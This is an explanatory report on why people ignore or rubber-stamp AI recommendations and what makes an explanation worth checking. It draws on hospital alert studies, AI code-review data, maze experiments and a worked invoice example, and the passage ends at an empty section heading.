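# Why reviewers ignore unexplained AI recommendations, and what makes an explanation actionable

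## What a reviewer can do with an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is a specific action or verdict that an AI system proposes for a person to accept, change or reject. For example, a radiology program marks a brain scan as abnormal, a hiring tool scores a candidate, or a coding agent (a language model that carries out a task in many steps) proposes running a command. The reviewer is the person who must decide what to do with the recommendation and is responsible for the result. Researchers call this arrangement AI-advised decision making. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines it as a process in which an AI system makes a recommendation about one instance of a task, possibly with an explanation, and a human then makes the final decision.

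That definition makes the explanation optional, and in practice it is often missing. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists in a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and determine bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without the underlying reasoning. In the extreme case, a bare recommendation, the reviewer gets no reason, evidence or statement of confidence.

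Reviewers may have to defend their decisions in court, and an AI output can make their position worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people played jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient a little over 56% of the time when the case mentioned no AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by the same team, in which 282 people judged radiologists who followed different routines. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who read it both before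 and after the flag. The participants in both studies were laypeople judging hypothetical cases, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, will require providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them, such as reviewers, to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

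### An invented example: invoice 4471

The example in this section is invented, and the later sections return to it. A company has an AI agent look through supplier invoices before payment. A clerk in the accounts department, who decides which invoices go out for payment, finds this message:

> Hold invoice 4471.

The agent's recommendation leaves out the facts behind it. The invoice bills 1,000 units at €48.20 each, or €48,200. At the contract price of €40.00, the total would be €40,000, so the excess is €8,200. Of the agent's last 100 flags of this kind, 62 were right. The agent could not read the shared mailbox where suppliers send price amendments. If an agreed amendment there raised the price to €48.20, the flag is wrong.

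### Four responses

The clerk can accept the recommendation without checking it, check it and then decide, redo the work from scratch, or ignore it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division, in which a person either relies on the AI or engages with the task, by verifying the AI's answer or doing the task alone. According to the paper, people choose by weighing effort against what a right answer is worth to them.

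**Accepting without checking.** The clerk clicks "hold" and moves on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people aren't checking, since most of the commands may well have been fine. The rejected plans suggest that users don't approve everything out of habit, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes a similar worry at banks, that staff miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

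**A reviewer can check the recommendation before deciding.** The clerk opens the contract, compares the prices and perhaps searches the mailbox. In the hospital that Lebovitz and her co-authors studied, only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently worked out how the AI result related to their own reading and reconciled the two where they differed. This took a good deal of time and effort from people who were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists regularly either ignored the AI result or accepted it without much reflection.

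The clerk can **do the work again** by setting the agent's message aside, reviewing the invoice independently, and then comparing the answers. Sometimes there is no easier way to check. Fok gives the example of a system that answers only yes or no when asked whether a maze has a path to the exit. A person who doesn't solve the maze can't verify the answer, and can only trust it blindly or disregard it.

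Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't guarantee a better result. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 0%. Physicians in one group had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. They scored 52% in the final block, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This was a laboratory task on a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training, so the gap may not carry over to other work.

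**Ignoring** a recommendation means the clerk never reads the message, or reads it and carries on exactly as before. An override is a recorded decision to act against the recommendation. If the company's log shows only that invoice 4471 went out for payment, nobody can tell whether the clerk ignored the recommendation or decided against it. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, under Colorado's new rules on automated decisions, the state will presume that a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. An employer whose recruiter ignored the score will need evidence of that, such as what else the recruiter looked at and how much time they had.

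The division is less clear when a recommendation has several parts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from a hospital database, all with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, an AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and in 3 of their 21 decisions they did not mention the recommendation on the screen. Two accepted some part of every recommendation. Three either followed the AI completely or decided alone, depending mostly on how sure they felt.

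The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating. They accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, or the drug but not the dose, or agreed with the plan but delayed part of it for a couple of hours. Even these twelve made half of their decisions without any influence from the AI. The researchers had deliberately picked moments where the AI departed from what most clinicians had done, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often clinicians ignore AI in general, and the variety of behaviour is the more useful finding. A clerk might negotiate by paying the undisputed €40,000 and holding back €8,200.

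### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Whether a response is either error depends on whether the recommendation is correct, which the reviewer usually doesn't know at the time.

| Response | If the recommendation is right | If the recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | Right decision at almost no effort | Overreliance |
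| Check, then decide | Right decision if the check is sound; underreliance if a poor check leads to rejection | Right decision if the check finds the error; otherwise overreliance |
| Do the work again | Right decision at the full cost of the task; underreliance if the reviewer's own wrong answer prevails | Right decision if the reviewer's own answer is right |
| Ignore | Underreliance | No harm from the recommendation |

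Researchers disagree about which error deserves more attention. Vasconcelos and colleagues say overreliance is the more common one in experiments. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, found a higher rate of underreliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show that underreliance happened about twice as often as overreliance. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems confirmed a team's wrong answer.

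The errors also differ in the harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) is about community health workers who ask a chatbot questions. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas one who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. On that reasoning, designers should guard against overreliance first. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) objects that underreliance can do as much harm and that researchers have studied it less.

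The risk of ignoring a recommendation depends on what happens by default. If the clerk ignores a correct flag on invoice 4471, the payment goes out and the company loses €8,200, at least until it gets the money back. Accepting a wrong flag makes a supplier wait for money it is owed, so paying this invoice as usual is not obviously the safe choice.

These definitions are problematic because they judge a decision by how it turned out. Fok calls this outcome-graded reliance and imagines two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok instead proposes strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than the person would. That seems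 a fairer way to judge a reviewer's conduct. But experiments still commonly use the outcome-graded sense, and both terms have that sense here, so a clerk who overrelied on one occasion was not necessarily careless.

### What can come with a recommendation

The experiments mostly test two kinds of explanation. A narrative explanation argues for the recommendation in ordinary prose, usually written by a language model. For the invoice, it might read, "This looks like an overcharge, because the supplier has billed well above the agreed rate." A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the model's output, for instance "unit price +0.52, order size +0.08, supplier's payment history −0.11".

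The sepsis study used a chart of the second type. It showed the five variables that contributed most to the model's classification of the patient's condition, and how far each was from the average. One clinician had assumed the advice was based on central venous pressure, a measure of pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart instead pointed to blood urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function, and the clinician had to guess at the connection.

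A message can also give the reviewer facts about the case and about the limits of the agent's own work. For invoice 4471, four sentences are enough:

> The agent recommends holding invoice 4471 because it bills 1,000 units at €48.20 each, but the supplier's contract sets the price at €40.00. The total is €8,200 more than it would be at the contract price. Of the last 100 flags of this kind, 62 were right. The agent could not read the shared mailbox where suppliers send price amendments.

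The first sentence names the source records, the documents that the claim is based on and that the clerk can open. The second states the comparison, the third the uncertainty, and the last what the agent did not consult. The recommended action is the same as in the bare version. Evidence is needed to determine whether the extra sentences make the message an actionable explanation, one that lets the clerk check the flag with little effort or choose a better action.

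### Following advice and deciding well

Psychologists have long studied how people use advice with the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such studies typically measure how often people accept the advice, while other studies test whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.

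It is hard to tell from agreement alone whether a reviewer even accepted a recommendation. Clinicians in the sepsis study chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they could see its recommendation and 33% of the time when they could not, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because that also depends on whether the person was right beforehand and what the advice changed. They found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of those used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced staff.

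The measures can differ widely on the same invoice flags. Suppose three clerks each handle the last 100 flags, 62 of which were right.

- One follows every flag and decides 62 cases correctly.
- Another follows 62 flags chosen at random. On average 38.4 of those are right, and 14.4 of the 38 rejected flags are wrong, which makes about 53 correct decisions.
- The remaining clerk checks well, follows exactly the 62 right flags, and decides all 100 correctly.

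The random clerk and the careful clerk follow the same number of recommendations. A manager who wanted clerks to follow more recommendations would prefer the clerk who follows them all.

Even people who can always tell right advice from wrong can still make poor decisions. Fok imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when it is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in their accuracy without it.

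An experiment that adds an explanation to a recommendation can therefore test separately whether reviewers follow the recommendation more often and whether they make better decisions.

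## How often recommendations are ignored, and for what reasons

Most figures on ignored recommendations come from usage logs, and the same log entry can result from very different behaviour. If invoice 4471 went out for payment despite the agent's flag, the clerk may never have opened the message, may have dismissed it out of habit, may have considered the flag and overridden it, or may have clicked "hold" and forgotten to tell the payments team. The difference matters because a better explanation can't help if nobody opens the message.

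### Hospital alerts

The best data on ignored recommendations comes from hospitals, where record systems alert doctors when, for example, a drug order exceeds the usual dose or conflicts with an allergy. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, so how often doctors ignore them doesn't predict how people will treat an AI agent. But like someone reviewing an AI agent's recommendations, the doctor gets unrequested advice in the middle of other work and is responsible for the result. Hospital researchers usually count an alert as overridden whenever the order goes ahead unchanged, whether or not the doctor read the alert, and the hospital figures here do the same.

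*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Part of that spread may come from how overrides are counted, as two studies of one emergency department in Seoul suggest. One of them, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee et al., 2020), examined 102,887 alerts, about 14 for every 100 drug orders, and found that physicians overrode 63.8% of them. Each alert was a line of text beside the order and needed no response, so the researchers inferred an override from the finished order. These data don't show how many alerts the physicians read. There is indirect evidence that they read some, because they overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and a difference remained after the researchers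 adjusted for the type of alert and drug.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, went back to the same department and read the patient records behind 382 later alerts. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of these and followed 182. But in at least 155 of the 182, a physician had dropped the order and then placed an identical one within 48 hours, which brings the number of overrides to at least 355.

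*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert tested in a trial at 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, the alert recommended starting a blood pressure drug or changing the dose. The doctor had to accept the recommendation, postpone it to the next visit or choose a reason for overriding it. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it 14.6% of the time.

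The reason doctors chose most often, in 283 of the 742 overrides, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. In 188 they chose reviewing the chart, and in 179 talking to the patient. Samal and colleagues conclude that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. That is plausible, but a doctor who hadn't read it also had to choose a reason from the list to continue the visit.

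Accepting the alert put the recommended orders in a basket for the doctor to sign, but doctors signed them only about a third of the time. Yet doctors who saw the alerts ordered the recommended treatment more often than doctors in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), apparently because some ordered it outside the alert. Their patients' blood pressure also improved more. Measuring only clicks inside the alert would have missed these benefits.

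### Comments from AI code reviewers

Programmers now get this kind of advice from AI systems. On GitHub, where programmers share code and review each other's changes, an AI agent can comment on particular lines of a proposed change, often with replacement code. Studies of what happens to these comments get very different results, largely because they count different things.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked 54,713 comments from three agents to see whether someone on the project had marked each comment's thread as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents ended up in the project. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether later changes to a file dealt with the comment.

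| Study | What counted as uptake | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% | Not studied |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |

The tools that Sun and colleagues studied ran mostly on models of the GPT-4 generation or older, so the lowest figures are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between AI and human reviewers also appears in Zhong's data, which run to November 2025.

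The highest figures in the table need the most caution, because marking a thread as resolved takes one click and doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026) makes this argument in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* and tests a crude rule that counts a comment as addressed once the lines it refers to have changed. When the problem was still present, the rule counted it as fixed nearly three-quarters of the time. Alenezi used small artificial programs, so the rate in real projects may be quite different.

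An unresolved comment is just as hard to interpret, because the developer may not have read it or may have fixed the problem without replying. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia's data, only 1,056 got any reply. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of conversations started by an AI agent end with its first comment.

Developers' replies show that measures of ignored recommendations can err in both directions. Cynthia and colleagues classified 470 discussions under unresolved comments and found 114 in which developers had accepted the advice but not marked the thread as resolved. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 suggestions that drew a response but that the project did not adopt. In 24.0% of these, the developer fixed the problem another way, so the comment was probably useful even though it counts as unadopted. In 11.2%, someone wrote that the problem was fixed, but the researchers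 could find no matching code change.

### How often the reviewer was right

A high override rate is reasonable if the advice is often wrong. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged each case in the Seoul records. They found only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate and considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified. Park and colleagues had chosen 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode, so alerts in general are probably appropriate more often than this. The judges, rating independently, agreed only moderately about the alerts and even less about the physicians' responses.

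The overall override rate in the same data is misleading. Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, close to the 92.7% that were inappropriate, but they overrode more than half of the appropriate alerts (15 of 28). They were right most of the time mainly because almost every alert deserved rejection, and there is little sign here that they could identify the appropriate ones.

Other hospitals' results vary too much to show whether doctors are generally right to override alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Doctors were mostly right to override allergy warnings (63.4% to 100%). The range was 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings and 27% to 87.5% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. In one of the kidney studies, doctors overrode 78.2% of the warnings, and fewer than a third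 of those overrides were appropriate. So a hospital has to check each type of alert in its own system to find out whether its doctors are ignoring good advice.

Managers at an auto-parts retailer did much worse than the Seoul physicians. The company sells nearly half a million different parts, but a typical store has room for only about 25,000, so a predictive model recommends which to stock. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by the researchers who studied the company, reports that managers overrode the model about 48% of the time in one product category. They made the right decision in 53% of cases. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they let a recommendation stand that they could have improved.

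By these figures, only about 10 of every 48 overrides were right. If the managers had always followed the model, they would have been right in roughly 80% of cases instead of 53%. The researchers put more weight on the cases where managers improved on the model's recommendations, such as new products.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, also set at an auto-parts retailer, found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The loss came from products with mature or declining sales, while overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage.

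### Why reviewers ignore recommendations

The best-documented reason for ignoring recommendations is that they are wrong or unnecessary. In Zhong's sample of unadopted code suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect and another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the developer had already handled. Lin and Liang (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, found a similar pattern for the agent CodeRabbit, whose rejected comments were mainly false positives, repetitions or suggestions outside the scope of the change.

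Machine learning doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms in hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of the model's positive predictions were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, so nurses and doctors had little reason to assume that a patient was free of sepsis because the model hadn't flagged them.

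Too many useless alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which people begin to overlook even important ones. The 15 good alerts that the Seoul physicians overrode are consistent with this, but they are too few to prove it. In Yoo's data, residents, who are still in training, overrode a larger share of alerts (64.2%) than the most senior physicians did (55.9%).

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center accepted 12.3% of 2.99 million alerts over two years. One reminder, about decisions still to be made on patients' home medications, fired 625,525 times, and staff accepted it about 2% of the time.

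Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict which alerts staff would reject, then used the patterns it found to propose situations in which specific alerts could be switched off. One warning about painkillers in pregnancy, for instance, had been firing on the postpartum ward, where the women had already given birth. The proposals that matched changes the hospital had made, or that clinicians thought correct, would have removed 9.3% of all alert firings.

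The clinicians rejected other proposals. Staff in one psychiatric consultation service seldom accepted an alert about patients at risk of suicide, so the software proposed switching it off for them. The clinicians thought the alert was appropriate and that the staff might need more training.

The alert in the kidney trial annoyed the doctors because it appeared as soon as they opened the record. One typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Others said the decision wasn't theirs to make, since a specialist was managing the patient's kidneys or someone else was the patient's regular doctor.

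Sending an alert to someone who has a clear next step can help. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that sent a machine-learning alert to nurses, who decided whether to tell a physician. The designers chose nurses because they open patients' charts more often than physicians do. The nurses reported about 55% of the alerts to a physician, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurses presumably reported the more convincing cases, so the alert may not explain all of the improvement.

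Reviewers may also be under pressure to reject advice they have the authority to follow. Some of the auto-parts stores belong to independent owners, who tend to worry about cash and see the model as a way of selling them more stock. When managers overrode the model for these stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The reductions were often worse decisions, because the part would probably have sold.

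Reviewers often know something the system doesn't. In 112 of the 470 code discussions, the developer explained that the code was intentional. Most of these replies came from the project's most experienced developers. Doctors in the kidney trial wrote that the patient had once reacted badly to the drug, or had normal blood pressure at home. The auto-parts managers were also more useful for new products, where the model had little sales history. A reviewer of invoice 4471 might similarly know about an agreed price amendment.

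Habit and personal preference explain some of the remaining cases. In 10.2% of Zhong's sample, the developer preferred a different implementation or style. Doctors postponed 182 kidney alerts, and postponed 18 of those again at a later visit.

### How much a missing explanation could account for

Some reviewers complain that they can't see the basis for an alert. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health workers' views, lists opaque algorithms among the reasons for distrust, along with false alarms, alert fatigue and complexity. Poly and colleagues also link excessive overrides to alerts that don't clearly explain why they fired. Neither review estimates how many overrides result from missing explanations. The datasets above didn't come from experiments that added or removed explanations, so they can only set rough limits on that number.

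A better explanation could have corrected at most 4% of the overrides of the Seoul alerts, because only 15 of the 355 were unjustified. It might have saved time on the other 340 if it had helped physicians see quickly why the rule didn't fit the patient, but the study didn't measure time.

In the kidney trial, doctors overrode most of the alerts even though each one showed the criteria that had triggered it, relevant facts about the patient and links to treatment guidelines. A missing explanation therefore can't be the main cause of those overrides. Still, the list of override reasons had no option such as "I can't see why you recommend this", so a doctor with that objection would have had to type it in. The typed comments that Samal and colleagues quote are about the patient, the timing or whose job it was.

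Almost 99% of the code-review comments in Cynthia's data contained some kind of explanation. The few without one were accepted more often, at 83.7%, but most concerned simple matters such as documentation and naming. Developers questioned the basis of the agent's claim in only 12 of the 470 discussions, for instance by asking it to check again.

Ready-made code made a clearer difference. Developers accepted 75.5% of the comments that included a change they could apply directly, and 64.6% of the others. This evidence is observational, and fixes may be easier for agents to write when the problem is simple, but the gap suggests that the effort needed to act on a comment matters as well as the reasons given for it.

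All these counts depend on people who responded. More than 90% of the unresolved code comments got no reply, and a developer who skips a comment because it looks baseless is unlikely to say so. So the true share could be higher than 12 in 470.

A missing explanation could have mattered most at the auto-parts retailer, where most of the managers' overrides were mistakes and the managers had no explicit information about how well the model performed. If they had known that it was right about four times in five, they might have overridden it less. But the owners of independent stores would still have wanted less stock, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that preference from the effect of the missing information.

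## When reviewing an agent's output costs more than it saves

Companies often bring in AI agents to save staff time, but someone still has to check whether the agent's recommendations are right. If checking a recommendation takes enough time and effort, the reviewer would have finished sooner without the agent.

### The time account for one item

The time that an agent saves a reviewer on one item is

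saving = d − (r + c + q·f)

Here d is the time the reviewer would take to do the task unaided, r is the time to read the recommendation, and c is the time to check it. q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and f is the extra time to deal with a wrong one. The formula assumes that the reviewer always checks and that the check always gives the right answer.

Suppose the clerk would have reviewed invoice 4471 anyway, spending 15 minutes finding the contract, comparing the prices and looking for amendments. The agent's flags are wrong 38% of the time, and clearing a wrong one takes 5 minutes. These times are invented too.

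| Minutes per flag | Read (r) | Check (c) | Wrong flags (q·f) | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | 1 | 14 | 1.9 | 16.9 | −1.9 |
| Explained flag | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

If the flag has no explanation, the clerk has to do almost the whole review to find out whether the agent is right. The explained flag gives both prices and names the contract and the unread mailbox, so the clerk can go straight to them.

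The agent is equally accurate in both rows. Even an agent that was never wrong would save no time with bare flags if the clerk kept checking them, because reading and checking alone take 15 minutes. In this example, faster checking saves more time than perfect accuracy.

The result also depends on how much work remains after the reviewer finds that a recommendation is wrong. Once the clerk knows that a flag is wrong, the right decision is usually obvious. In other tasks, such as fixing a program, knowing that an answer is wrong may not reveal the right one. If the clerk had to restart the review after each wrong flag, f would be 15 minutes and the explained flag would save only 4.3 minutes.

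### Flags that create new work

Many companies don't review every invoice. If nobody would have looked at invoice 4471, d is zero and the flag can't save any time. It adds 16.9 minutes of work without an explanation and 6.9 with one, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more money than that work costs.

If an hour of the clerk's time costs €40, reviewing a bare flag costs €11.27 and reviewing an explained one costs €4.60. Only 62% of flags are right, so to break even, each correct flag has to save an average of €18.17 if it is bare or €7.42 if it is explained. The €8,200 excess on invoice 4471 is far above both figures, so even a bare flag is worth checking. A flag for a €10 overcharge is worth checking only if it comes with the explanation.

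The clerk may not have time to review every flag worth reviewing. In a seven-hour day, the clerk can review 24 unexplained flags or 60 explained ones. If the agent produces 60 flags a day without explanations, the clerk leaves 36 unchecked.

Many hospital alerts create new work in this way, because the doctor would otherwise have placed the order. A doctor who checked all the Seoul alerts would have had to read about 14 to find an appropriate one.

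### Testing the account with mazes

The effort of checking may also determine whether people check at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't do this. In one experiment, people estimated a meal's calories from a photo, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as making the original estimate.

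Researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the main version of the explanation, a highlighted line showed the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

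| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Size of the maze, with or without the highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the others |
| 2 (340, half of them from study 1) | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | The highlighted route led to less overreliance |
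| 3 (286, only 31 of them new) | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Nobody overrelied when the line turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version |
| 4 (114 people) | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 (76 people) | The pay people would give up to get the explanation | People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

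The second study is the most useful for designing explanations. Its written directions described the same kind of route as the highlighted line but did no better than no explanation. The fourth study supports the account's other claim, that people make more effort when a right answer is worth more to them.

In the first study, the researchers had predicted that the route would also help in medium mazes, but it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That is possible, but their account doesn't specify in advance how hard a maze must be for the route to help. Someone who tried a large maze, got lost and gave up would also end up with the AI's answer, so the results don't prove that people decided not to check it.

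A highlighted route through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Few workplace explanations can prove an answer right. The participants had little at stake, too.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), which simulates people who learn from their peers whether to check an AI's work, offers mixed support. The effort of checking was one of the two strongest influences on overreliance in the riskiest conditions, but making checks easier did not reduce regret, the simulation's measure of the harm from overreliance. Making people's checks visible to their peers worked better and led almost everyone to check. These results depend on assumptions about how people behave, so they are weaker evidence than the maze results.

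### Why some reviewers ignore and others rubber-stamp

People are less likely to check a recommendation when checking takes a lot of time or effort, but they still have to accept or ignore it. Their choice depends on whether wrongly accepting it or wrongly ignoring it would be worse for them.

Suppose two clerks receive the same flags. One gets the blame for overpayments, so a missed overcharge causes 60 minutes of trouble and a wrongly held invoice causes 20. The other deals with angry suppliers, so a missed overcharge causes 15 minutes of trouble and a wrongly held invoice 60. Once they have read the flag, these are the average costs of each response:

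| Minutes per flag | Accept unchecked | Ignore | Check a bare flag | Check an explained flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk blamed for overpayments | 7.6 | 37.2 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| Clerk who deals with suppliers | 22.8 | 9.3 | 15.9 | 4.9 |

When flags come without an explanation, the first clerk does best by holding every invoice without checking it, and the second does best by ignoring every flag. Checking takes both clerks the same effort, and both would check if the flags came with the explanation, but a manager could wrongly conclude that the first trusts the AI too much and the second too little. Similarly, Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers of AI-written code can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

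Reviewers' behavior also depends on what happens if they do nothing. The Seoul alerts needed no response, so ignoring them took no effort. A coding agent stops at a permission prompt until the user approves or rejects the request, so a user who wants the work to continue has to answer. This may be one reason approval rates for these prompts are so high.

Accepting AI output unchecked is common. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes anyone who has ever done so, and it doesn't show how often they did or whether checking would have been hard. They also mention that the consulting firm Deloitte apologised for an A$440,000 report for the Australian government after AI-generated errors came to light.

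### Work passed on to colleagues

In an office, one person often saves time by using AI while another has to check the result. The best-known evidence concerns "workslop", AI-generated content that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the company ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

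BetterUp sells coaching, which it recommends as a way to prevent workslop, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It estimates that workslop costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the time figures behind it come from people's memories, and recipients may have had to guess whether AI wrote what they received. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) calls the total a back-of-the-envelope estimate and points out that employees wrote bad memos and presentations long before AI.

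A later paper by the same team, *Workslop*, found similar results in a representative survey of 962 US desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month. The two surveys differ much more on how many people send it. In the later survey, 52.7% admitted to sending at least some, whereas Axios reports 18% of AI users for the earlier one.

Microsoft employees have the same complaint. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues asked them what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work they receive. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Of those who answered, 18.9% described colleagues who passed on unchecked claims, needless length or work that the recipient had to redo. One objected to having to "do more work understanding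 what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another 14 people complained about AI content that arrives with a request to verify it, which doesn't make the checking any easier. Because the researchers specifically asked about bad practice, these figures don't show how often any of this happens.

AI can also add to its users' workload. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student interviewed by Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, spent eight months observing work at a US technology company with 200 employees, and she and a colleague conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' description of "frequent checking of AI outputs" and constant switching between tasks. A study of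 one company can't show how much of the extra load came from checking, and some of it came from employees choosing to do more.

In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, one participant found reviewing and debugging AI-generated code more exhausting than writing it from scratch. Other participants said that AI made their work easier.

### Reviewing code written by agents

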